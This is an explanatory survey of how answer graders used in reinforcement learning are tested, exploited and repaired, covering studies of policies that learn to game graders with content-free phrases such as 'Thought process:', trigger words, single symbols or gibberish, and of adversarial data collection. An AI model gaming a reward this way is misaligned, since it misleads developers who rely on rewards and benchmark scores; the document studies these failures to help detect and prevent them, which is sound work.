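Testers can group a grader's errors by cause and use each group to create new training examples. Liu and colleagues did this for CompassVerifier, though they started from ordinary model answers rather than a search. Experts reviewed 5,000 automatically labelled answers and explained why the labels were wrong. Liu and colleagues clustered the explanations into more than 20 types of error. They then used DeepSeek-V3 to write 34 templates, each describing a kind of question and a kind of mistake, and to generate about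 24,000 training examples from the templates.

Adding these examples raised the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on VerifierBench from 84.0% to 86.4%. Adding equivalent versions of complicated formulas instead raised it to 86.7%, and adding both raised it to 87.5%. The model learns some of the same things from both kinds of data, since the separate gains of 2.4 and 2.7 points add up to more than the combined gain of 3.5.

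It is unclear how much of this improvement comes from better resistance to wrong answers. Many of the templates cover right answers that graders reject, such as answers converted to another unit, and accuracy doesn't separate these errors from accepting wrong answers. A new search against the trained grader would be a better test because it could look for mistakes that the templates don't cover.

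### What the number of errors found can show

A search usually finds more errors than a fixed list does because it concentrates on the kinds of cases that have already exposed errors. For the same reason, its success rate is a poor measure of how often a grader errs in ordinary use. The share of cases that exposed a bug in Ray's faulty mathematics grader rose from 51% in the first round to 100% in the second solely because the cases were chosen differently.

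A longer search or a better source of variations can raise the count further without any change in the grader. Gupta and Joshi describe searches over token sequences that pushed the false acceptance rate above 90% for 22 of 24 combinations of grader and dataset, but they treat this as an upper bound because more realistic additions raised the rate to at most 58%. A search that finds nothing is also hard to interpret, because the grader may be sound or the search may have started from poor seeds.

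The tester can still measure how often the grader accepts each wording the search finds, by testing it on a new random sample of questions, as in the tests of content-free answers. To work out how much the wording would inflate a benchmark score, the tester also needs to know how often the model being graded writes it. The model probably almost never writes "mental process" unless training has rewarded it for doing so.

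## Training runs in which the graded model finds the grader's errors

In RLVR, a wrong answer that the grader accepts can spread until the policy writes little else.

### How a false acceptance becomes a habit

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common RLVR algorithm, compares the reward for each answer with the rewards for the whole group of answers to the same question. In the notation of Gupta and Joshi, the advantage of answer i is

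Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards),

leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The algorithm makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely.

Suppose the policy writes eight answers to the train question. Three are "3 hours", four are wrong durations, and one is just "Thought process:". The table lists the advantage of each answer.

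| Answer | Grader makes no mistake | Grader accepts "Thought process:" |
|---|---|---|
| "3 hours" (three answers) | +1.29 | +1.00 |
| A wrong duration (four answers) | −0.77 | −1.00 |
| "Thought process:" (one answer) | −0.77 | +1.00 |

When the grader wrongly accepts "Thought process:" as an answer, training reinforces that phrase as strongly as it would a correct answer such as "3 hours". The model can give the same phrase in response to any question, so each false acceptance also makes it slightly more likely on the rest of the training set.

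Hard questions make this worse. If all eight answers are wrong and the grader rejects them all, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the question. If the grader wrongly accepts one, that answer gets an advantage of +2.65 and the others get −0.38, so the policy learns only from the grader's error.

Once all eight answers use the phrase and the grader accepts them all, the advantages return to zero, so the reward no longer pushes the policy back towards real answers.

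### Two runs in which the policy found a flaw

Zhao and colleagues began studying content-free answers after a failed run in which the model learned to exploit the grader's errors. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 30,000 questions with Qwen2.5-72B as the grader, using REINFORCE, an older method than GRPO, with four answers per question. During training, the responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens. On 5,000 other questions, the trained model wrote only "Thought Process:" 94.26% of the time and only "Let's solve this problem step by step." another 3%. The grader accepted about 90% of the model's responses, so the model would have looked excellent to anyone watching only the reward.

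Huang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics with rewards from their hybrid of Math-Verify and a language model. At each checkpoint, they compared the reward with GPT-4o's independent grades of the policy's answers to 1,000 training questions.

With R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B, a grader fine-tuned for the study, the reward matched GPT-4o's verdicts for about 450 iterations. The reward then jumped, and the share of answers that GPT-4o accepted later fell steeply. The policy had begun to answer with a single symbol, such as "{", or with long stretches of gibberish.

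On ordinary answers, the fine-tuned grader recovered 62% of the right answers that Math-Verify had missed, compared with 49% before fine-tuning. But training with the original grader produced a better policy. At their best checkpoints, the policies averaged 57.3% on mathematics benchmarks with the original grader, 55.6% with the fine-tuned one, and 55.0% with Math-Verify alone. Yan and colleagues had found that more accurate graders generally train better policies, but here the more accurate grader was also easier to exploit.

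Huang and colleagues then repeated the training with xVerify-3B, the discriminative grader that had accepted almost no content-free answers in their fixed tests. The reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's verdicts throughout. This is good evidence that xVerify-3B is robust, but weaker evidence that discriminative graders in general are, because xVerify-3B is also larger than the fine-tuned grader and its size may explain the result. GPT-4o also accepts some content-free answers, so its agreement with a grader does not prove that both are right.

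### Why random errors do less harm

If a grader makes its mistakes at random, regardless of what the answer says, a right answer earns 1 − FR on average and a wrong one earns FA, a difference of 1 − FA − FR. With FA at 20% and FR at 10%, a right answer earns 0.7 more than a wrong one instead of 1 more. The measured gap between two models on a benchmark is multiplied by the same factor. The policy still learns to give right answers, but more slowly, and it can't improve its chances of being accepted through wording alone.

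Gupta and Joshi point out that the factor is exact only if the algorithm subtracts the group mean without dividing by the standard deviation. If FA and FR add up to 100%, the reward contains no information about correctness. If they add up to more than that, wrong answers receive more reward than right ones.

A trigger is a word or pattern that makes the grader accept a wrong answer. Suppose a grader accepts every answer that contains a certain phrase. Without the phrase, it rejects all wrong answers and 10% of right ones. An answer with the phrase then gets a reward of 1, while a right answer without it gets 0.9 on average, so training favours the phrase. If the policy rarely writes the phrase at first, a tester will measure a tiny FA before training, but FA can rise towards 100% as the policy learns the phrase.

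Policies can tolerate many random grading errors, but there is a limit. Gupta and Joshi cite runs in which Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on a mathematics benchmark even though the trainers had reversed the rewards on 40% of the questions. It reached 75.9% with correct rewards. Llama 3.1 8B collapsed when they reversed the rewards on 30%.

### Planted errors in an arithmetic task

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) compared random errors with triggers by planting both in an otherwise exact grader. The questions were sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, so a program could always check whether an answer was right. They trained Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B for 500 steps with each faulty grader and tested the models on 500 new questions.

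| Planted error | Qwen3-1.7B, accuracy after training | OLMo3-7B, accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects half of right answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects right answers that use a common LaTeX marker | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
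| Accepts anything containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Before training, Qwen was right 20.6% of the time and OLMo 16.2%. Random grader errors made little difference to Qwen's accuracy but reduced OLMo's by up to 13.5 points within the 500 steps, so errors that only slow learning can still produce a worse model when the number of training steps is fixed. The "python" trigger left both models far below their starting accuracy.

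Both keywords guaranteed acceptance by the grader, but they led to different behavior. Models using "Certainly" put the word in front of mostly normal solutions, and their accuracy stalled because right and wrong answers now earned the same reward. Models using "python" wrote something like Python code and then made up its output, which was usually wrong.

Egashira and colleagues measured this difference by using the exact grader to calculate the advantage of every answer that contains the trigger, then averaging the results. They call this average the conditional advantage. A positive value means that answers with the trigger tend to be better than the rest of their group. They then trained OLMo3-7B with 51 different three-word triggers.

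| Trigger | Frequency before training | Conditional advantage | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |

The last two phrases have nearly the same conditional advantage, but only the more common one caused the model to eventually repeat its instructions instead of answering. The policy stopped writing "let me verify" and learned to do the arithmetic.

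A trigger also has to work often enough for a model to exploit it. When "python" guaranteed acceptance only 80% of the time, neither model collapsed completely, and Qwen's accuracy began to recover after about 100 steps. At 50%, neither model exploited the trigger. Gupta and Joshi attribute this to a low conditional advantage, but that can't be the reason, because conditional advantage comes from the exact grader and doesn't depend on how often the faulty one accepts the trigger. Perhaps correct answers were soon rewarded more often than the trigger. Before training, Qwen was already right 53% of the time when its answers were sampled less randomly, so a little training may have been enough.

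The grader's false acceptance rate before training was a poor predictor of how much its errors harmed the trained models. In one comparison, Egashira and colleagues changed the grader that accepted approximate answers so that it accepted them only on one side of the right answer. The changed grader accepted fewer wrong answers before training, but the models trained with it did worse, especially OLMo. The researchers suggest that the one-sided errors taught the models to consistently overestimate or underestimate.

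Policies also learned to avoid false rejections. One grader rejected every correct answer written in English, and at first nearly all correct answers were in English. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to add repetitive words that caused errors in the language detector. Both then improved at arithmetic, because an answer still had to be correct to earn a reward.

### What the policy carries over to new questions

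A policy that exploits a grader's errors on its training questions might also exploit them on new ones. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, studied this in 814 training runs. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B to answer short factual questions or say "I don't know". An accepted answer earned a reward of 1, a rejected answer 0, and "I don't know" 0.5. Most of the model judges saw no reference answer, so their error rates don't apply to reference-based graders, but the runs indicate which kinds of error a policy will also exploit on new questions.

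The wrong answers that the policy learned for individual questions mostly did not carry over to other questions. One artificial grader used a hash function to choose a fixed 35% of wrong answers to accept, with no meaningful pattern. After the policy trained against it, this grader accepted 83–85% of the policy's wrong answers to training questions but only 35–36% of its wrong answers to new ones, the rate expected by chance. The policy had seen each training question about five times, often enough to memorize which wrong answers the grader accepted. A policy can therefore exploit errors that have no pattern if the grader repeats them for the same answer.

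The form of an answer did carry over to new questions. The policy wrote longer answers to them in all eight runs with a grader that favored long answers. This fits Zhao and colleagues' finding that their policy used "Thought process:", which is also a matter of form, on questions outside its training set.

The policies also learned to avoid whole categories of question in which the judges tended to reject correct answers. The training set included 12 questions about capitals of former states, such as Yugoslavia, that Llama had answered correctly. A strict Qwen judge rejected 11 of those answers. After training, Llama replied "I don't know" to 98% of the 187 other former-state capital questions it had previously answered correctly. When Yue and Vance blocked that reply, Llama gave the right capital about 94% of the time, so training hadn't erased the answers.

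To confirm the cause, they copied another judge's rejections and changed only the verdicts on those 12 answers. Llama refused 31% of the former-state capitals in the new questions when the grader rejected none of the 12, 85% when it rejected four, and 97% when it rejected all 12.

A judge that could see the reference answer caused no such loss. But string matching against references caused broader refusal on NQ-open, a set of search questions, where it rejected 37–39% of right answers. Llama then declined to answer 70% of new questions, and four of the six Qwen runs produced a model that declined them all. Most RLVR training doesn't give half a point for declining, so the same false rejections might do less harm there. Still, an overall FR wouldn't show that a grader rejects most right answers of one kind. Yue and Vance recommend checking rejections by kind of question before training.

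### Why the training record cannot reveal accepted errors

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) prove in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* that a developer who uses only what a training run produces cannot, in general, find the wrong answers that the grader accepted. This holds even if the developer records every question, answer and verdict, along with the policy's parameters and gradients. The proof assumes a fixed grader that never rejects a right answer.

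The argument compares a possible situation in which every answer the grader accepts is right with one in which some are wrong. The grader gives the same verdicts in both, and training depends only on the verdicts, so the records have the same distribution. An alarm based on the record must therefore go off equally often whether or not the grader has accepted wrong answers.

Even if we know that some accepted answers are wrong, we can't tell from the record which ones. For the same reason, no adjustment based only on the record can guarantee fewer accepted errors without also reducing right answers. If the right answers and the accepted errors swapped places, the record would look the same, but an adjustment that had removed errors would now remove right answers.

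A rising reward can therefore hide falling accuracy. Let p be the share of answers that the grader accepts, and q the share of accepted answers that are wrong. The policy's accuracy is p × (1 − q), but the record contains only p. If p rises from 60% to 80% while q rises from 10% to 40%, accuracy falls from 54% to 48%. Moya and colleagues also find that a rise in q can lead to further rises, since a larger q gives accepted errors more influence on the next update.

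People can still spot an accepted error by using information from outside the record. Anyone who reads "Thought process:" knows that it doesn't answer the question, and GPT-4o's verdicts in Huang and colleagues' runs also came from outside the record. Developers therefore need to audit accepted answers using labels from another source.

Moya and colleagues tested a way to use such audits during training. Their method makes audited errors less likely and adjusts each update to avoid slowing the overall rise in acceptance. In their test, the policy had to replace digits according to a set of rules, and the faulty grader checked only the last two. Each prompt contained a hint with a wrong beginning and the right ending, so the policy could pass by copying the hint.

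| Training of Qwen2-0.5B | Correct on test prompts |
|---|---|
| No audits (grader accepted 99.4%) | 2.2% |
| Audits of a quarter of accepted answers | 95.2% |
| Audits of all accepted answers | 97.2% |

The results are encouraging, but this flaw was simple, every prompt contained a way to exploit it, and the audit labels were always right. Partial audits may work less well when a grader has many unrelated flaws, because a sample could miss some of them.

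Egashira and colleagues tried a simpler remedy, replacing the faulty grader with the exact one at regular intervals. Using the exact grader every tenth step largely restored accuracy where the faulty grader's errors had made it stall, but preventing the "python" collapse required using it every second step. In most cases the policy kept writing the trigger but learned to combine it with right answers, so it could still exploit the flaw if the exact checks stopped.

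### What training adds to fixed tests, and what it can miss

A training run can expose errors that no tester thought of. Huang and colleagues, for example, based their 13 test patterns on the symbols and gibberish that their policy had discovered. Training also shows which errors a policy will exploit and how much those errors harm the policy.

A training run without problems is weaker evidence about a grader, because the policy may be too weak to find a flaw. The original version of Huang and colleagues' fine-tuned grader caused no visible problems in training, although it accepted 23.6% of empty symbols in their fixed test. They suspect that a stronger policy would have exploited this weakness. Similarly, when Egashira and colleagues trained an instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B with the "python" trigger, the model never wrote the word, and training went almost as well as with an exact grader.

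Whether a run finds the grader's errors also depends on chance. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which five of ten runs with different random seeds collapsed, mostly into empty answers. A developer who tried only one run could easily have concluded that the grader was safe. Even a run that collapses may reveal only one flaw. Once Zhao and colleagues' policy had found a phrase that earned a reward about 90% of the time, finding another could raise its reward only slightly.

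Fixed tests may predict how training will fail if they measure more than an error rate. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) trained small models to explain access-control decisions, a task where a program can determine which reasons are relevant. Before training, they measured how often each faulty grader scored the worse of two explanations higher, and whether its scores were too high or too low. Together with a short pilot run, these measurements predicted the type of failure but didn't reliably predict its size. One grader didn't penalize irrelevant reasons, so the model trained with it learned to pad its explanations with them. The faulty grader's score reached 0.94, while the true score fell from 0.73 to 0.67. Nobody has shown that the same measurements work for answer matching.

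The evidence also comes from a narrow range of models. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model, and few trained a model with more than 32 billion parameters. Stronger policies might find flaws that these models missed, or they might exploit flaws less because they get enough reward from correct answers.

Qwen models can also improve for reasons that have little to do with the grader. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 21.4 points on a mathematics benchmark with random rewards and 29.1 points with correct ones. Llama and OLMo models gained little from random rewards or got worse. Researchers still disagree about the cause, and one possibility is that the Qwen model had already seen the benchmark's questions. Until they settle it, a higher benchmark score for a Qwen policy is weak evidence that its grader was rewarding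 right answers.

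## Collecting misjudged answers in rounds, with people and models

A policy in training usually settles on the first flaw that earns a reward, but people trying to fool a grader can look for many. In adversarial data collection in rounds, developers repair the grader after each batch of mistakes, and people then search the repaired version for new flaws. The method became popular around 2020 for building harder benchmarks and training sets for language models, and most of the evidence about how well it works comes from those projects rather than from graders.

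### Three rounds of Adversarial NLI

Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of deciding whether a passage makes a statement definitely correct, definitely incorrect, or neither. Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial NLI*, paid crowd workers to write statements that a model would misclassify. Each writer received a passage and one of these three labels, wrote a statement to fit the label, and saw the model's prediction. If the model was right, the writer tried again, up to five times in the first round and ten times in later ones.

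When the model was wrong, at least two other people labelled the statement, and Nie and colleagues dropped it if the writer and the checkers could not agree. In one example, the passage explains that melee weapons, unlike ranged weapons, are for hand-to-hand fighting, and the statement says they are good for both ranged and hand-to-hand fighting. The model labelled the statement correct. Two checkers labelled it incorrect and a third chose "neither".

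After each round, Nie and colleagues trained a new model on everything the writers had produced, including statements that had not fooled the old model. They also set aside a test set containing only confirmed errors. The first round used BERT, and the later rounds used several copies of RoBERTa, a stronger successor. A randomly chosen copy answered each attempt so that writers could not exploit the quirks of just one. The first two rounds used passages from Wikipedia, and the third added passages from news, fiction, speeches and how-to guides.

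| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 3, Wikipedia only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | BERT | RoBERTa | RoBERTa | RoBERTa |
| Apparent errors | 29.7% | 16.6% | 17.5% | 14.8% |
| Confirmed errors | 18.3% | 8.1% | 8.6% | 6.9% |
| Average tries per passage | 3.4 | 6.4 | 6.4 | 7.4 |
| Average time per confirmed error | 199 s | 355 s | 284 s | 337 s |

On Wikipedia passages, confirmed errors fell from 18.3% of statements to 6.9% over three rounds. Most of the drop came between the first two rounds, when Nie and colleagues also switched from BERT to RoBERTa. Between the second and third rounds, with the same kind of model, the rate fell only from 8.1% to 6.9%. Retraining probably helped, but by less than the full drop.

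People confirmed 62% of the apparent errors in the first round and about half in the later ones. So as the model improved, a larger share of its apparent errors were cases where the writer was wrong or the label was debatable. These unconfirmed items were also much less useful for training, and in the later rounds, models trained on them did no better than chance.

### A grader inside the loop

*Beat the AI* (Bartolo, Roberts and colleagues, 2020) applied the idea to questions about Wikipedia passages. The team ran three separate collections of 12,000 questions, each against a stronger model than the last, instead of retraining one model. Writers fooled the weakest model, BiDAF, 59% of the time, BERT 47% and RoBERTa 44%. The questions also got harder for people. When three more people answered each question, at least one found the expected answer for 88% of the questions written against BiDAF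 and 83% of those written against RoBERTa. The project cost about $27,000.

The software used an automatic grader to tell writers whether the model had failed. The grader counted the model's answer as right if its word-overlap score against the writer's answer was above 40%. Romero Diaz, Anioł and Culnan (2022), in *Collecting high-quality adversarial data for machine reading comprehension tasks*, later wrote 100 questions under the same rule. By their own judgement, they fooled the model on 55, but the grader passed ten of those 55 wrong answers (18%). In one case, the right answer was a sequel to *Tinker Tailor Soldier Spy*. The model gave the title of the original film, which passed because it shared enough words with the right answer.

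A false acceptance of this kind removes a good item from the collection, because the software marks the writer's attempt as a failure. Romero Diaz and colleagues suggested using a trained language model to support or replace the overlap rule, but that model would make different errors. The problem doesn't arise when the grader is being tested, because people only have to decide whether its verdict is correct.

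Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Dynabench*, turned the method into a public platform with four tasks, including NLI and hate speech detection. Between 33% and 44% of the collected items were confirmed model errors, depending on the task. Kiela and colleagues warn that writers may focus so much on the latest model's weaknesses that retrained models lose earlier abilities. They recommend testing each new model on every earlier round as well. They estimate that an Adversarial NLI item costs about $1.00, compared with $0.50 to $0.64 for items in two ordinary NLI datasets.

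### Whether training on the collected items helps

Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021), in *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, tested whether the extra money spent on adversarial data collection produces better models. They randomly assigned crowd workers to write questions meant to fool BERT, questions meant to fool another model called ELECTRA, or ordinary questions with no model present. All three groups saw the same passages and earned $0.75 for five questions. The first two groups earned another $0.15 for each question that fooled the model. The study took seven months and cost about $50,000.

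Training on adversarial questions usually improved results on other adversarial test sets. RoBERTa, for example, scored 6 to 10 points higher on the three *Beat the AI* sets than it did after training on ordinary questions. On 12 more varied test sets, training on ordinary questions usually worked better. BERT scored significantly higher with it on nine of the 12, and on at least six of them the difference was more than ten points.

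One likely reason is that people asked different questions when they were trying to fool BERT. They asked fewer about dates and people, which BERT may have handled well, and more that needed arithmetic. Kaushik and colleagues also found that a random sample of these writers' questions usually made better training data than only the questions that had fooled the model, so a developer who throws away the failed attempts is probably wasting useful data.

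Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021), in *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, suspected that one round was too few. They collected natural language inference (NLI) data over 20 rounds on ten passages and compared three methods: no model, a fixed model, and a model retrained after every round. Writers produced 550 statements per round for each method. Other workers labelled the statements without seeing the writer's label, and Wallace and colleagues kept a statement only if all three workers, or four out of five, agreed. For the final test, experts wrote about 1,000 statements without a model.

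Ordinary collection gave the best results only in the first four rounds. After 20 rounds, the model trained with the retrained-model method was right 84.4% of the time and made 26% fewer errors than the one trained on ordinary data. People were right 93.2% of the time. Each adversarial item cost about twice as much as an ordinary one, but Wallace and colleagues consider the method more cost-effective in the long run because accuracy with ordinary data had levelled off.

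The two studies are compatible. Kaushik and colleagues collected a single round, and after one round Wallace and colleagues also got better results from ordinary data. The advantage in later rounds, however, was on new statements about the same ten passages, and the three methods performed about equally on other NLI test sets. If graders behave similarly, many rounds should help most on questions like those used for collection. A developer who can run only one or two rounds might do better to label ordinary answers.

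### Overfitting to one model

A test set collected against one model puts that model at a disadvantage. Phang, Chen and colleagues measured this with 18 models in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021). In most of their experiments, an algorithm used one model to remove the easy items from an existing test set. The model used for filtering nearly always fell in the ranking, often by several places, and the order of the other models changed too. The filtered sets also contained more items on which annotators had disagreed.

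They found signs of the same problem in items written by people. On the second and third rounds of Adversarial NLI, most models scored around chance, but RoBERTa, which the writers had been trying to fool, scored well below it.

The same thing would happen with graders. Suppose a tester collects 200 wrong answers that grader A accepts and then runs grader B on them. A has failed on all 200 because they were chosen that way, so B will almost certainly look better, even if it is just as easy to fool. To compare the two fairly, the tester should search equally hard for errors in each and count the confirmed ones.

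Kiela and colleagues recommend putting several different models in the loop to make the items less specific to any one of them. With graders, this may add less variety than you would expect from the number of models. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine frontier judges made such similar mistakes that together they were equivalent to about two independent votes.

### Hard for models and easy for people

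An item can also be hard because it is badly written. Sung, Gor and colleagues (2024), in *Is your benchmark truly adversarial?*, proposed a measure called AdvScore that is high for items that skilled people get right and models get wrong. It uses item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the skill of each test taker and the difficulty of each item together. The probability that a person or model answers an item correctly is

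σ(γ × (β − θ)),

where β is the test taker's skill, θ is the item's difficulty, and γ measures how sharply the item separates stronger test takers from weaker ones. The function σ converts any number into a probability and gives 50% at zero. Let μ be this probability for skilled people minus the probability for skilled models. Then

AdvScore = μ × (1 + κ) / (1 + δ),

where κ rises from 0 towards 1 as γ grows, and δ measures how much experts differ on the item.

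Skill helps little on an ambiguous item, so the item's γ is close to zero. The formula then gives both people and models a probability near 50%, which makes μ small and the score low. This effect probably matters more than the explicit penalty for disagreement. In the four datasets that Sung and colleagues compared, δ averaged at most 0.11, which lowers a score by only about a tenth.

Sung and colleagues also tracked the four datasets from 2020 to 2024, adding newer models each year. TrickMe, a set of trivia questions, had the highest score in 2020, but its score then fell sharply. Two others had negative scores from 2022 on, meaning models did better on them than people. A collection of hard items therefore goes out of date. The newest models in this comparison are more than two years old.

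The ideal item for testing a grader is a wrong answer that the grader accepts but careful people reject without hesitation. The answer "Thought process:" is an extreme example.

### The procedure for a grader

A grader chooses between two labels, so the method needs few changes:

1. Write a wrong answer. The writer sees the question, the reference answer and the grading rule, and writes a candidate that breaks the rule but might pass. A language model can supply drafts.
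2. Query the grader with its usual prompt and settings. Show the writer the verdict, allow a fixed number of further tries, and record every attempt, including the failures.
3. Have people who cannot see the verdict confirm that the answer is wrong. Mix the accepted answers with rejected ones and with right answers, or the annotators will soon guess that everything they see is supposed to be wrong.
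4. Set aside some of the confirmed errors and never use them for repair. Choose them by question and by writer, so that the grader can't pass the test by learning one person's habits.
5. Use the remaining errors to retrain the grader or change its prompt.
6. Start again with the repaired grader, and keep the held-out errors from every earlier round in the test.

Repeated attempts can uncover more misjudged answers. Gupta and Joshi describe an automatic search for wrong programs that pass a coding benchmark's tests. It found one for 18.4% of the sampled tasks in a single attempt and for 28.5% when it could keep trying.

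The grader accepted every held-out error when the writers submitted it, but if its verdicts vary from run to run, it will reject some of them the next time even if it hasn't been changed. In the second round of Adversarial NLI, the RoBERTa model got 19% of that round's test set right before any retraining on that round, because the writers had often fooled a different copy of the model. As a control, a developer should therefore run the old grader on the held-out errors again and count only the repaired grader's improvement over that score.

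### One round in numbers

Suppose writers produce 1,000 wrong answers at $0.60 each, and the grader accepts 170 of them. Two annotators judge each accepted answer, at $0.25 per verdict. The accepted answers are mixed with 170 others so that the annotators can't tell which ones the grader accepted, and these others are judged in the same way. A third annotator judges the 40 answers on which the first two disagree. The acceptance and confirmation rates are close to those in the later rounds of Adversarial NLI, and the prices are invented.

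| | Number | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 1,000 | $600 |
| Acceptances | 170 | negligible |
| Answers that annotators judge | 340 | $180 |
| Confirmed errors | 85 | |
| Total | | $780 |
| Cost per confirmed error | | $9.18 |

Suppose 60 of the other 85 acceptances turn out to be right answers and 25 remain unclear. A developer who skipped the check would report twice as many errors as the annotators confirmed. Worse, the training data would include 60 right answers labeled "wrong".

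If the repair works, each confirmed error costs more to find in the next round. Suppose the grader now accepts 80 of 1,000 attempts and annotators confirm 32 of those as errors. Writing the attempts still costs $600 and the cost of checking falls to $85, so each confirmed error costs about $21. This increase is a useful sign of progress as long as the writers, their instructions and their pay stay the same.

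The time needed to find an error varies widely. Crowd workers on Adversarial NLI needed three to six minutes per confirmed error. Romero Diaz and colleagues, who have postgraduate training in linguistics and language processing, faced a stronger model and needed about 26 minutes per success when working alone. In pairs, they needed 46 minutes of combined working time.

A single round also gives an imprecise estimate of how well the repair worked. If the developer holds out 25 of the 85 confirmed errors and the repaired grader accepts five of them, its true acceptance rate for errors like these could be from about 9% to 39%.

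### Right answers in odd forms

The reference already gives the correct answer, so an annotator only has to judge whether the other answer matches it. They can compare "2 hours 50 minutes" with "3 hours" as the length of a train journey without knowing anything about the train, whereas an NLI checker has to work out what a whole passage implies. Annotators still need to see the grading rule when an answer is rounded or vague.

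A more important difference is the balance of labels. Writers for Adversarial NLI worked towards all three labels, and Nie and colleagues balanced the test sets, so a model could not do well by favouring one label. If writers for a grader produce only wrong answers, every confirmed error has the label "wrong", and the easiest thing for the grader to learn is to reject more answers. Its results on the held-out errors would then improve while it rejected more and more right answers.

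Graders that run tests on code have had a similar problem. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which language models wrote new tests to catch wrong programs that the old tests had passed. The new tests were defective 61.9% of the time, rejecting the reference solution itself.

Writers therefore also need to look for right answers that the grader rejects. For the train question, they might try "an eighth of a day". The developer can pay the same bonus for these as for wrong answers that pass, and annotators can check both in the same batch. To balance the two kinds of error, Master-RM's developers instead kept ordinary examples in the training data.

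Pairs of nearly identical answers are especially useful. In the later rounds of the hate speech project on Dynabench, annotators made a small edit to each of about half the entries to reverse its label. A writer testing a grader could pair "2 hours 50 minutes", which is wrong, with "2 hours 60 minutes", which is an odd way to write the right answer. The grader can't separate these by style and has to compare the durations. The writer can also change the question instead of the answer. If the train arrives at 12:30 instead, "2 hours 50 minutes" becomes right, so the same answer appears with both labels.

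After each repair, the developer should measure false acceptances on the held-out wrong answers and false rejections on held-out right ones. Testing the grader on an ordinary labelled set is also worthwhile, since most answers it will grade in use are not adversarial.

### How far this has gone with graders

The answer-matching projects described earlier mostly collected errors only once. Master-RM was trained on one batch of truncated solutions, and the hard subsets of labelled benchmarks were each selected once. Several of the other steps have been used with related kinds of grader.

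*AgentSynth* (2025) tests how often a model that decides whether a software agent has completed a computer task wrongly accepts failures and wrongly rejects successes. It takes runs that people had confirmed as successful and alters their outcomes. Some changes made the task fail in a small way, such as saving a file under an almost correct name, and others were harmless. The grader accepted 12% of the near misses and 94% of the harmless variants. The test was run only once, and the grader was not repaired afterwards.

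*What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) includes a step for repairing graders that consist of software tests. Language models from two families looked for wrong code changes among those that had passed, without seeing the tests or the reference solution. The researchers turned the confirmed counterexamples into new tests. To protect correct answers, they kept a new test only if it was still passed by the reference solution and by every other change that the models had not labelled as wrongly accepted. This left 493 new tests for 143 tasks.

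Two of the researchers also judged 15 of the supposedly wrong changes without seeing the models' verdicts. One agreed that 10 were wrong, and the other agreed on 12. The sample is small, but it suggests that language models can't yet replace people in the confirmation step without mislabelling some right answers.

*OPV* (2025) describes a model that checks the steps of long solutions and was retrained over repeated rounds. In each round, the model judged every sampled solution several times, experts annotated mainly those on which its verdicts varied most, and the developers retrained it. Selecting solutions this way tends to miss wrong ones that the model accepts every time, so the developers added a small share of solutions with consistent verdicts. A writer who is trying to fool a grader looks for the grader's consistent mistakes from the start.

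Searching again after a repair matters because the first search rarely finds every failure. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which retraining a grader on failures found by an automatic search prevented collapses in later training runs. The retrained grader still accepted about 9% to 31% of the failures found by a fresh search, which a retest on the old failures alone would have missed.

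## What human annotators disagree about, and how a label is chosen

Many tests of graders count a verdict as an error when it conflicts with a human label. But if two careful people would label the same answer differently, the conflict may show only that the verdict matches one person's label and not the other's.

### Causes of disagreement

*PEDANTS* (Li, Mondal and colleagues, 2024) gives seven written rules for judging answers, adapted from quiz competitions, where players complain if the judges are inconsistent. Most of the examples below come from that paper. The π example comes from Zhao, Shi and Shi, and the word list comes from Liu and colleagues' test set.

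| Cause | Question | Reference | Candidate | What is in doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How specific to be | Which fibre-optic instrument might a surgeon use to look inside you? | laparoscope | endoscope | whether the more general term is enough |
| Extra information | Which insect family often has protective colouring? | beetle | beetle and Formicidae (ants) | whether the addition spoils a right answer |
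| Numerical tolerance | a calculation involving π | 1 + π | 1 + 3.14 | whether rounding is allowed |
| Ambiguous question | When did the Golden State Warriors win the NBA championship? | 2015, 2017 | 2022 | whether any one title will do |
| Doubtful reference | On which capital did Kropotkin write a 19th-century entry? | Moscow | Saint Petersburg | whether to follow the reference, since Saint Petersburg was then Russia's capital |
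| Slip | Sort these 17 words alphabetically | … ocean, octennial … | … octennial, ocean … | nothing, but the swap is easy to miss |

How specific an answer must be depends on the question. *CFMatch* (Li, Mondal and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of *PEDANTS*, accepts "1945" for "Sep 2, 1945" because the question asks in what year the Second World War ended. *PEDANTS* rejects "2021" for "Jan 20, 2021" because the question asks when Joe Biden became president. Both answers leave out the day and month, and many people would accept "2021" in conversation.

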